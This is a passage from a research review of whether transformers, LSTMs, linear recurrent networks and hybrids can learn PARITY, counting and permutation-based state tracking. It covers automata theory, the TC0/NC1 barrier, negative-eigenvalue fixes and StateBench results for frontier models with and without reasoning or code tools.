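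The control for this experiment is flawed. It was meant to check that GPT-4 could learn the majority rule at all, and it used examples in which the majority differed from the first bit. But "the opposite of the first bit" also fits all of these examples and gives the same answer as the majority rule on the test input. GPT-4 may therefore have used a simple rule in both the experiment and the control.

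Two benchmarks from 2025 require models to choose or write hypotheses explicitly, but they score a preference for simple hypotheses differently. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, human annotators had to choose the most concise hypothesis that explains the observations, so a preference for simplicity counts as success. *HypoSpace* requires the whole set of hypotheses that fit, so the same preference lowers the score. Many models in *HypoSpace* produced too many simple hypotheses. On the hard Boolean problems, none of them found any of the correct formulas with four or five operators, even when most of their answers were valid.

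*HypoSpace* interprets this as systematic avoidance of complex formulas, but the models may have been unable to find them. Showing each model a simple and a complex formula that both fit, then asking it to label a new input, would test its preference without requiring it to search for formulas. The tested models are also more than a year old, and reasoning has improved so much since then that newer models may score above zero.

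## Automata and permutations: transformers against modern recurrent networks

Most of the evidence that recurrent networks are good at PARITY comes from LSTMs and other older designs. Many newer recurrent networks fail at it as badly as transformers, because they update their state differently. Researchers use finite automata to compare the designs.

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, a starting state and a rule δ that determines the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

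q_t = δ(q_(t−1), x_t)

An automaton for PARITY needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and each 1 in the input switches it from one to the other. Following an automaton's state through a sequence is the simplest form of state tracking.

### Composing permutations

A harder automaton keeps track of the order of five objects. Each symbol is a permutation, an instruction for rearranging the objects, and the 120 possible orders are the states. Changing any one permutation in the sequence changes the final order, so the task is as sensitive as PARITY. Unlike PARITY, it can't be solved by counting the instructions of each kind, because their sequence also matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the same swaps in reverse order give CABDE.

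Combining neighboring permutations in pairs is faster than applying them one by one. Combining the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on reduces 100 permutations to 50 in one round and to a single permutation after seven. A million permutations take 20 rounds. Each round uses the results of the previous one, so a network that does one round per layer needs more layers for longer sequences.

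With three objects, a network can avoid this growth by counting. It needs to track whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and to count rotations modulo 3, with each rotation's direction depending on the swaps before it. Both take a fixed number of layers. The problem with five objects cannot be reduced to counting this way.

Some other fixed-depth method might still exist, and the argument against it relies on the conjecture that two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, are different. TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, using polynomially many gates that can each count any number of inputs. In NC1, each gate takes only a few inputs, but the number of layers can grow with log n, where n is the input length. David Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. A TC0 circuit for this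 task would therefore make the two classes equal, which most researchers doubt. TC0 circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose numerical precision grows no faster than log n, so these transformers can't solve the task either unless the classes are equal.

Altabaa and colleagues still treated the conjecture as unproved in October 2026, which is the latest evidence on its status. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the barrier would disappear, but training might still fail to find a solution.

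Everyday tasks can contain the same problem. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that tracking a chessboard is equally hard if each move lists only its start and target squares, because a short series of moves can swap two pieces. Other examples are programs that swap variables and stories in which people trade coins.

### Shortcuts in shallow transformers

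*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that simulates T steps of an automaton with far fewer than T layers. It proves that transformers with about log T layers can do this for every finite automaton, by repeatedly combining neighboring state changes instead of computing the states in order.

A transformer can simulate many automata with a fixed number of layers, regardless of the length of the sequence. In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem showing that automata can be broken down into simpler parts. Unless the automaton contains something like the permutations of five objects, these parts are counters that start over at a fixed number and memory cells that keep the last value written to them. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, so the number of layers needed depends on the automaton's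 size, although the layers may have to be extremely wide.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences. More complex automata required deeper networks. In one task, a walker moves left and right along a row of cells with a wall at each end. Some attention heads learned to find the walker's latest contact with a wall, as in a two-layer shortcut the team had built by hand.

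PARITY was among the 19 automata, so these transformers learned it at 100 bits, far longer than the inputs on which training on final answers has worked. One likely reason is that the training data gave the correct state after every symbol. The network computed all the running parities in one pass, without reading its own answers, but the labels for the first few positions gave it short, easy cases to start from. Another experiment supports this explanation. As the researchers hid more of the labels for permutations of five objects, the transformers stopped finding good solutions, while LSTMs were unaffected. The reported results are also from the best run only, and training was unreliable. Accuracy varied greatly between runs and sometimes fell again after rising.

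The solutions broke down on unfamiliar data. A transformer that computes PARITY by counting the ones must learn whether each count is odd or even. Random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8 percent of the time, so a string with 80 ones has a count that almost never appears in training. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from one half, and was lower for strings with rare counts. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped but did not solve the problem. LSTMs kept perfect accuracy in all these tests, as did transformers that learned to write down each state and favor recent symbols.

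### Two mechanisms inside language models

Several methods could produce the same answers on familiar sequences, so Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the networks' internal workings. They trained GPT-2 models and models from Pythia, an open family of language models, to compose up to 100 permutations of three or five objects, again with a label at every step. Some models started from pretrained weights and others from random ones.

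The models learned one of two mechanisms. The first is the merging method, in which each layer doubles the number of permutations whose combined effect is stored at a position. In the second, the early layers determine whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which narrows the 120 possible orders of five objects to 60. Later layers then identify the correct order by merging. The team found no sign that any model applied the permutations one at a time or solved the whole task in a fixed number of layers.

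One test changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations at a single layer for an opening stretch of positions. The length of the stretch needed to bring back the original answer grew exponentially with the layer's depth. Merging would produce this pattern, because each layer moves information about the first permutation into products stored at later positions. In a second test, a simple classifier could read the parity of the swaps from early layers in models of one type but not the other. Li and colleagues caution that such patterns are necessary signs of a mechanism but do not prove that a model uses it.

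The models that used parity learned to compute it correctly over all 100 steps before they learned to produce correct orders. The first thing they learned was thus one of the most sensitive functions. Every part of the answer in this task depends on the whole input and is highly sensitive, so a preference for low sensitivity doesn't help determine which part a network learns first. Parity is the part that a transformer can compute by counting.

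The models that used only merging generally did better on long sequences. Which mechanism a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn merging if they were pretrained and the parity method if they were not. The order of the training data could also affect which mechanism a model learned. Training pretrained Pythia models on parity first consistently made them learn the parity method instead. It is still unknown whether models use either mechanism to follow events in ordinary text.

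### Nonlinear and linear updates

An LSTM computes its new state as a nonlinear function of the old one, so a computer has to process the symbols one after another. This makes training on long texts slow. Many newer recurrent networks use a linear update instead:

h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + b_t

Here h_t is the state, and the matrix A_t and the vector b_t can depend on the current symbol. Two updates in a row have the same form as one:

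h_2 = (A_2 · A_1) · h_0 + (A_2 · b_1 + b_2)

A computer can therefore merge neighboring updates, just as it can merge permutations, and process n symbols in about log n rounds. Nonlinear updates generally don't combine into such a compact form.

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) quantify this difference. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20. Nonlinear networks can solve problems that probably require about (log n)² rounds, or 256 to 400, even with ideal hardware. But they can compute more than linear networks. In one experiment, only nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

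State-space models, linear recurrent networks such as S4 and Mamba, drop the nonlinearity and also restrict the matrix that updates the state. S4 uses the same matrix at every step. Mamba's matrix depends on the symbol, but it is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, so they can't capture how the result of composing permutations depends on their order. In the 2024 paper, Merrill and colleagues proved that TC0 circuits can simulate both designs at any fixed depth, so the same barrier applies to them as to transformers, even though they keep a running state.

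The accompanying experiment used three tasks with 60 states each: addition modulo 60, even permutations of five objects, and even permutations of four objects combined with addition modulo 5. A simple nonlinear network with one layer and a modified S4 in which the symbol determines the whole matrix both learned all three tasks at every length tested. On both permutation tasks, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. TC0 circuits can solve the task with four objects, so the barrier does not explain why that task also needed more layers. Either these networks cannot represent a solution that works at every length, or training does not find one.

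### A state that changes sign

For PARITY, a linear network needs only one number as its state. The state starts at 1. The network multiplies it by −1 when it reads a 1 and leaves it unchanged when it reads a 0. On the string 1011, the state goes through −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 means that the number of ones is odd.

Standard Mamba cannot do this because its multipliers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a network multiplies its state by 0.9 and adds 1 each time it reads a 1. On a string of ones, the state goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on toward 10. After 100 ones, the next one changes the state by less than 0.00003, which is too small a change to store in a 16-bit number near 10. With a multiplier of exactly 1, the state is a count of the ones, but it keeps growing, and the next layer still has to compute whether it is odd.

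Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended this argument to matrices in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches the state in a particular direction. When the matrix is a single number, the eigenvalue is that number. They proved that a linear recurrent network with finite precision, however many layers it has, cannot compute PARITY at every length if all the eigenvalues of its matrices are positive or zero.

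The remedy is to replace Mamba's multiplier s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The researchers made a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear network whose matrix mixes the entries of the state. They trained each network on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested it on sequences of 40 to 256 symbols. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect. The sLSTM and mLSTM are newer relatives of the LSTM.

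| Network | State update | PARITY | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| sLSTM | Nonlinear | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| mLSTM | Linear | 0.087 | 0.040 |
| Mamba | Linear, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, modified | Linear, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | Linear, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, modified | Linear, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

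Only the range of the eigenvalues changed, so the result is strong evidence that the range caused the failure on PARITY. Modular arithmetic needs more than a change of sign. Counting modulo 3, for example, requires the state to rotate through three values, which Mamba's real diagonal matrices cannot produce.

The modified DeltaNet can also swap two entries of the state by reversing the difference between them. The original can shrink that difference to zero but not reverse it, which leaves both entries at their average and loses the information about which was which. With one layer, the modified version learned to track five objects when each input symbol either swapped two of them or changed nothing. The original, even with five layers, handled sequences only slightly longer than those in training.

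Arbitrary permutations of five objects were still too hard for DeltaNet, because they can take four swaps and it performs one per symbol. With each permutation spread over four symbols, a modified five-layer DeltaNet remained accurate up to about 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly on all versions of the task, with or without negative eigenvalues. These results suggest that negative eigenvalues are enough for PARITY, but that permutations also require a matrix that mixes entries.

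### Combining attention and recurrence

Recurrent networks have a fixed-size state, so they cannot store an arbitrarily long list and look up any item in it later, which attention does easily. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested hybrid models, which contain both recurrent and attention layers, on a task that requires both tracking changes and looking up items. A short program stores a list of bits and five variables that each point to a position in the list. After a series of swaps between the variables, the model has to give the bit that one of them now points to.

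They proved that a hybrid can solve this task at every length by tracking the swaps in its recurrent layers and looking up the bit with attention. A recurrent network cannot because its state is too small, and a transformer cannot unless TC0 equals NC1. They then trained small models on this task and on its two halves, using Gated DeltaNet for the recurrent layers. The figures are for the largest setting, with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both.

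| Model | Tracking swaps | Looking up a bit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Falls rapidly with length | Near-perfect | Falls with length |
| Recurrent, negative eigenvalues | Near-perfect | 68% | Falls with length |
| Recurrent, no negative eigenvalues | 22% | 67% | Weak |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues | Near-perfect | 100% | Near-perfect |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |
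| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid did little better than guessing on the combined task. Adding recurrent layers to a transformer is therefore not enough to improve state tracking. The training data included intermediate states, so the results do not show that these models would learn from final answers alone.

The same team built a language model with 7 billion parameters and three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It matched Olmo 3, a comparable transformer, on a broad knowledge test after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. On a long-context test with 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why an advantage on formal problems should help with general knowledge, but they suggest that a more expressive network can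 learn more of the many small tasks contained in ordinary text.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a different explanation, in which the linear layers provide knowledge and very short-range skills, and attention recalls information from more than a few hundred tokens back. If that is right, hybrids could do better for reasons unrelated to state tracking. Training two large hybrids that differ only in whether they allow negative eigenvalues would help decide between the two explanations.

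### Which recurrent networks are better at PARITY

The old claim that recurrent networks are better than transformers at PARITY holds for recurrent networks that can reverse a stored value when they read a 1. LSTMs can do this with their nonlinear update, and linear networks can do it with a negative eigenvalue. Many current designs have neither feature. According to Merrill and colleagues, the recurrent layers of the large hybrid language models Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 lack the negative-eigenvalue extension, so they give these models no obvious advantage on PARITY.

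Transformers and standard Mamba both scored close to zero on PARITY in the experiments of Grazzi and colleagues, but for different reasons. Mamba's finite-precision update cannot represent a solution that works at every length, and Mamba learned the task once a change to the update formula made such a solution possible. Transformers can represent a solution, but training does not find one that generalizes to longer strings. For permutations of five objects, fixed-depth transformers probably cannot represent a solution at all.

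An advantage on PARITY may not carry over to other parities. LSTMs overfitted when the parity depended on only 4 of 40 bits, while transformers learned that task well. Repeating the sparse-parity experiments with the modified DeltaNet, which can reverse its state, would show whether it overfits as the LSTMs did.

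## Frontier language models on parity, counting and state tracking

Researchers trained most of the small networks in these experiments on one task at a time. A large language model usually gets only a description of the task and a few examples, but it may be able to write out intermediate steps or run a program before answering. The same model can fail PARITY when it has to answer immediately and solve it after reasoning, so a score means little unless we know whether the model answered immediately, reasoned first, or used code or another tool.

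### Immediate answers

Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained models on many of their tasks: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They turned off reasoning in the models that had it. Each prompt described the task in English, gave three solved examples of size 12, and asked for only the answer. Test inputs came in eight lengths, from 8 to 128 bits or symbols, with 128 inputs at each length.

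As with the small transformers, the threshold was 90 percent of the gap between the best constant answer and a perfect score. On PARITY, a constant answer is right half the time, so a model needed 122 correct answers out of 128. On MAJORITY, it needed 123 because the researchers counted ties as a majority, which made "yes" right slightly more than half the time.

No model reached the threshold on PARITY or MAJORITY at 128 bits, although models had some success with MAJORITY on short strings. The table compares the best language model at length 128 with the best small transformer trained on the task at length 256.

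| Task | Small transformers | Language models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ALL (is every bit a 1?) | Solved | Solved |
| MAJORITY | Solved | Not solved |
| PARITY | Not solved | Not solved |
| INDEX (which symbol is at a given position?) | Solved | Not solved |
| EDGE EXISTENCE (is this connection in the list?) | Not solved | Solved |

MAJORITY is the most surprising failure, since small transformers learn it easily and even extend it to longer strings. Low sensitivity doesn't help explain this failure, because the language models solved ALL, which was more sensitive on the inputs they received. MAJORITY has an average sensitivity of about 9 on random 128-bit strings. For ALL, the average over the test inputs was about 64, because half of the strings consisted only of ones, and flipping any of the 128 bits in such a string changes the answer.

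Hahn and Rofin's theory assumes uniformly random strings, so this result does not contradict it, but it limits how much the theory can predict about language models. Altabaa and colleagues found that the sensitivity rule matched the results for small transformers in six of nine groups of tasks, but for language models in only two of seven.

The models probably did not fail MAJORITY by overlooking individual bits. In the ALL test, strings with at least one 0 had only 1.4 zeros on average, so a model often had to notice a single 0 among 127 ones. ALL and EDGE EXISTENCE require finding one item, whereas MAJORITY and PARITY require counting. INDEX also requires counting, though less obviously. The small transformers had a separate token for each position, but a language model given the number 57 has to find the symbol with 57 others before it.

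MAJORITY also requires a nearly exact count. The number of ones in a random 128-bit string has a standard deviation of only 5.7 around its mean of 64. A model that estimated this number with a typical error of 5 would get MAJORITY right about 77 percent of the time. To pass the test, its typical error would have to be below about 1. A small transformer can learn this precision from thousands of labelled strings, whereas a language model without reasoning has to rely on whatever counting ability it acquired in pretraining.

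### Counting letters and tokens

Counting the letters in a word is harder in one respect, because a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. If it cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the language model receives only three numbers, which do not show how the pieces are spelled. To count the r's, the model must have learned that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and it must then add these counts to get 3.

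If the user types "s t r a w b e r r y" instead, most tokenizers produce one token per letter, so counting a letter means counting identical tokens. Altabaa and colleagues also put spaces between the bits in their prompts, so the failures on PARITY and MAJORITY probably didn't happen because tokenization hid the individual bits.

Attention makes counting awkward. With a start token, the ten letters become eleven tokens. A head that weights them equally can compute the fraction that are r's, 3/11, but 300 r's among 1,100 tokens give the same fraction. To recover the count, the network needs a second quantity, such as the start token's share of the attention, 1/11. Dividing 3/11 by 1/11 gives 3.

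A head could also attend only to the r's and the start token. The start token's weight is then 1/(k + 1) for k r's, whatever the length of the text. The weight is 0.25 for 3 r's and 0.20 for 4, which are easy to tell apart, but the weights for 100 and 101 r's differ by only about 0.0001.

In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) studied which properties transformers can express among those that depend only on how often each token occurs, not on token order. They proved that even a transformer without positional information can express any combination of polynomial inequalities in the counts. MAJORITY is a single linear inequality. Another example is whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. In the team's experiments, transformers learned conditions of this type efficiently.

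A transformer whose attention only takes averages can compute products of counts with two layers. In the string aab, the first layer gives every position the share of b's, 1/3. The feedforward network then replaces this value with 0 wherever the letter is not a, and the second layer averages the results over all positions. This gives 2/9, the share of a's (2/3) times the share of b's (1/3).

No finite set of polynomial inequalities on symbol counts can define PARITY, because a polynomial in one variable changes sign only a limited number of times and so cannot separate all odd counts from all even ones. Sälzer and colleagues proved that transformers with averaging hard attention and no position information can express only the counting properties that such inequalities define. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built PARITY network avoids this limit by comparing the count with position information.

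*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) analyzes a different problem, which large vocabularies cause. For example, if three tokens have the two-entry vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (½, ½), the texts "ab" and "cc" have the same average, (½, ½), so the counts can't be recovered from it. With three entries, each token could have its own. The paper proves that when the vocabulary is larger than the number of entries, exact counting requires polynomially large weights, which makes it practically unlearnable for large vocabularies. In its experiments, performance changed sharply where the vocabulary size was about equal to the number of entries.

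Language models typically have far more tokens than entries per vector, so this limit could affect counting in ordinary text. It explains errors on strings of zeros and ones less convincingly, because the model has to distinguish only two symbols. The largest models in the experiments had 4 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open how much the bottleneck matters in much larger ones.

People usually avoid these difficulties by counting one item at a time, but a transformer can make only as many successive updates as it has layers, as *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out. Small transformers can still learn some forms of counting that work on sequences longer than those in training. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), networks with one or two layers struggled to do this but networks with four layers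 succeeded, although different forms of counting needed different position encodings.

### Answers after reasoning

Writing out the steps removes the limit on successive updates, because each written symbol becomes input for the next step. When Altabaa and colleagues reran GPT-5 on the same prompts with reasoning set to medium, it solved most tasks at every length up to 128, including PARITY and MAJORITY. Since the model and prompts were the same, the improvement came from reasoning.

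Three kinds of task remained unsolved: the AND of three bits at given positions, a test of nested brackets, and binary addition. The bracket test asked for every legal next symbol after each part of the string, and the researchers think this complicated answer format caused the failures. In binary addition, 3 to 25 percent of replies hit the output limit, depending on how the prompt presented the numbers. Excluding those replies would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some lengths, but not enough to count the task as solved.

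The effect is even larger for permutations. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to compose permutations of five objects. Without visible reasoning, it got only 3 of 100 answers right with two permutations, and its answers typically repeated the most recent permutation. With reasoning, it got 96 of 100 right with two permutations and all 200 right in tests with 8, 16 and 32. With 64 permutations, it found the correct final order in 24 of 25 cases. Every intermediate order was correct in only 6 of 8 cases with 128 permutations and 1 of 4 with 256.

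The theoretical limit on fixed-depth transformers cannot explain a failure on two permutations, because that limit concerns sequences of unlimited length. When researchers trained much smaller GPT-2 models on exactly this task, the models learned to compose up to 100 permutations without writing steps. Qwen's failure therefore reflects its training more than what its architecture can compute in a single pass.

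Lee also tested newer commercial models on longer sequences. Each document described five people in five rooms and listed up to 1,000 swaps, such as "X and Y swapped rooms". The models had to say where everyone ended up, and Lee told them not to run code. Lee used five documents of each length and marked an answer correct only if all five rooms were right.

| Model, with reasoning and no tools | Correct after 1,000 swaps |
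|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 of 5 |

In one document, everyone happened to end up where they had started, so a model could get that one right without tracking anything. The sample is also so small that a model that gets five out of five right could still have a true success rate as low as 55 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Still, success after 1,000 swaps requires great accuracy at each step. A model that updates the rooms one swap at a time can make an error on only about one swap in 10,000 if it is to get nine out of ten such documents right.

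The amount of reasoning suggests that at least one of the successful models worked this way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at every length. GPT-6.1 Sol used 24 tokens per swap at 100 swaps and 16 at 1,000. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every 1,000-swap document before finishing.

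### StateBench

Real documents and programs contain several kinds of change, and some are much easier to follow than swaps. *StateBench* (2026), an announcement by the AI research institute Ai2, gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife shortly before a murder. A reader needs only the latest handover to know who has the knife. The StateBench benchmark separates such cases from harder ones with four levels of difficulty, which Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) describe in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*.

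| Level | Example | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment ("r-trivial") | let x = 4 | Its first value |
| Reassignment ("aperiodic") | x = 4, later x = 2 | Its latest value |
| Self-reference ("soluble") | x = x + 5, with wraparound | The last reset and every addition since |
| Swaps ("general finite") | x and y trade values | The swaps and resets that moved values into x |

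These levels of state tracking differ in sensitivity, the number of single-symbol changes to the input that would change the output. Sensitivity grows more slowly than the length of the sequence on the first two levels, but on the last two it can grow in proportion to the length, as in PARITY.

Petty and colleagues generate a sequence of swaps and resets, then replace its assignments to make the other three versions. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same number of changes in the same places, so differences in score come from the kind of change. The sequences range from 8 to 64,000 assignments.

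The models tested were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all reasoning models. All four did well on fixed assignments and reassignments. On self-reference and swaps, their accuracy fell as inputs got longer and reached chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance is close to zero here because the models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options.

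Two open models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and its hybrid version, did much worse. They reached about 90 percent on reassignments but stayed at chance on swaps, even for the shortest sequences. The hybrid's recurrent layers can represent swaps, so its architecture does not explain its failure. Networks of only 275 million parameters learned swaps at their training lengths when trained on StateBench, but only if they had recurrent layers.

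*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* offers a possible reason for the gap between the levels. It examined how language models follow changes described in ordinary language, and found that the models retrieved the relevant facts at the last token and combined them there, instead of updating a state as they read. This method works well for finding a variable's latest value but is poorly suited to a long chain of swaps, where the relevant facts are scattered and depend on one another.

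Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent part of the Olmo hybrid, was trained directly on StateBench with at most 256 assignments and handled self-reference at up to 64,000, even without negative eigenvalues. This was surprising because Grazzi and colleagues had proved that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues cannot compute PARITY. Petty and colleagues attribute the conflict to rounding. The proof assumes exact multiplication, and they constructed a network that alternates between "even" and "odd" only because the computer rounds its numbers. Networks without negative eigenvalues may therefore be less limited in practice than the proof suggests, although on swaps their accuracy fell as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length.

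Within the swap level, sequences in which more steps affected the outcome were harder, even for networks that had learned the task. Ordering the training sequences by increasing sensitivity made almost no difference. The team also measured sensitivity in CRUXEval, a collection of short Python functions, by counting the steps at which changing a variable could alter the output. Sensitivity was very low in many functions and very high in many others, so the harder levels are relevant to real code.

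### The same problem in another format

StateBench presents each problem in six formats, including code assignments, spreadsheet edits and cube painting, with the same sequence of changes in each. Small pretrained models solved fixed assignments almost perfectly when the text looked like RULER, an older test of finding information in long documents, but scored close to chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet edits. The 7-billion-parameter models also did better on long sequences in the RULER format.

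Fixed assignments require only finding a variable's first value, so errors in composing changes cannot explain this gap. The models must have had trouble reading the spreadsheet edits. A single format could make a model look much better or worse at state tracking than it is. Petty and colleagues report each of these models' best score over the six formats, which reduces the influence of format but makes the scores optimistic.

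### Output limits and tools

A reasoning model can also fail a long problem because it runs out of output tokens. Lee repeated part of StateBench with a limit of 16,384 output tokens and counted the replies that reached the limit. In a further test, the models could write and run a program. Each figure in the table is out of 30 problems.

| Model | Problem and input length in tokens | Correct with reasoning | Cut off by the limit | Correct with a fourfold limit and more reasoning | Correct with code |
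|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Self-reference, 32,000 | 17 | 13 | – | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Swaps, 32,000 | 4 | 24 | – | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Self-reference, 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Swaps, 32,000 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Self-reference, 16,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Swaps, 16,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was right on all 17 self-reference problems that it finished, so its low score there reflects the limit, not its ability to track changes. On swaps it finished only six problems and got three right. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna usually finished but were still wrong, and raising the limit barely helped, so their failures look like real errors of tracking or reading.

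Code removed most of the errors in all six tests. When a program applies the changes, the number of steps no longer matters much, and the model only has to get the changes into the program correctly. In Lee's similar method, the model lists the changes in the text, and a small program outside the model applies them in order. This method gave 29 or 30 correct answers out of 30 on every row of the table. On the room-swap documents, it was also faster than reasoning, cutting the median time for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,000 swaps from 136 seconds to 10.

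These problems suit tools unusually well because each change is explicit. A simple pattern-matching program with no language model solved all the room-swap documents, taking less than a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. On 150 questions about facts that changed during long, ordinary conversations, however, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 94.7 percent by itself and 86.0 percent with the external program.

### The newest models and consistency

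The immediate-answer results of Altabaa and colleagues come from models released between 2024 and early 2026 and should not be assumed to hold for the models of December 2026. Neither StateBench nor Lee's experiments include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether those two models still fail PARITY or MAJORITY without reasoning. The only result for Gemini 4 is on the room-swap task, where it got four of five documents right with reasoning and no tools.

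Newer models may well do better, but a model that answers a question correctly once may still get it wrong on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google benchmark, measures this reliability with 544 easy questions in groups of four slightly different variants. The 18 models tested could solve nearly all the questions given several tries, but they were substantially inconsistent between tries and between variants.

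The inconsistency was mostly in basic visual perception, where more reasoning helped little. By contrast, on the text-based tasks above, GPT-5 failed PARITY without reasoning but solved it with reasoning. The benchmark's overall scores cover many elementary skills, so they do not show how reliably a model counts. A direct test would give the newest models the same PARITY and MAJORITY strings many times in each of the three conditions, and report the share of strings they get right on every attempt.
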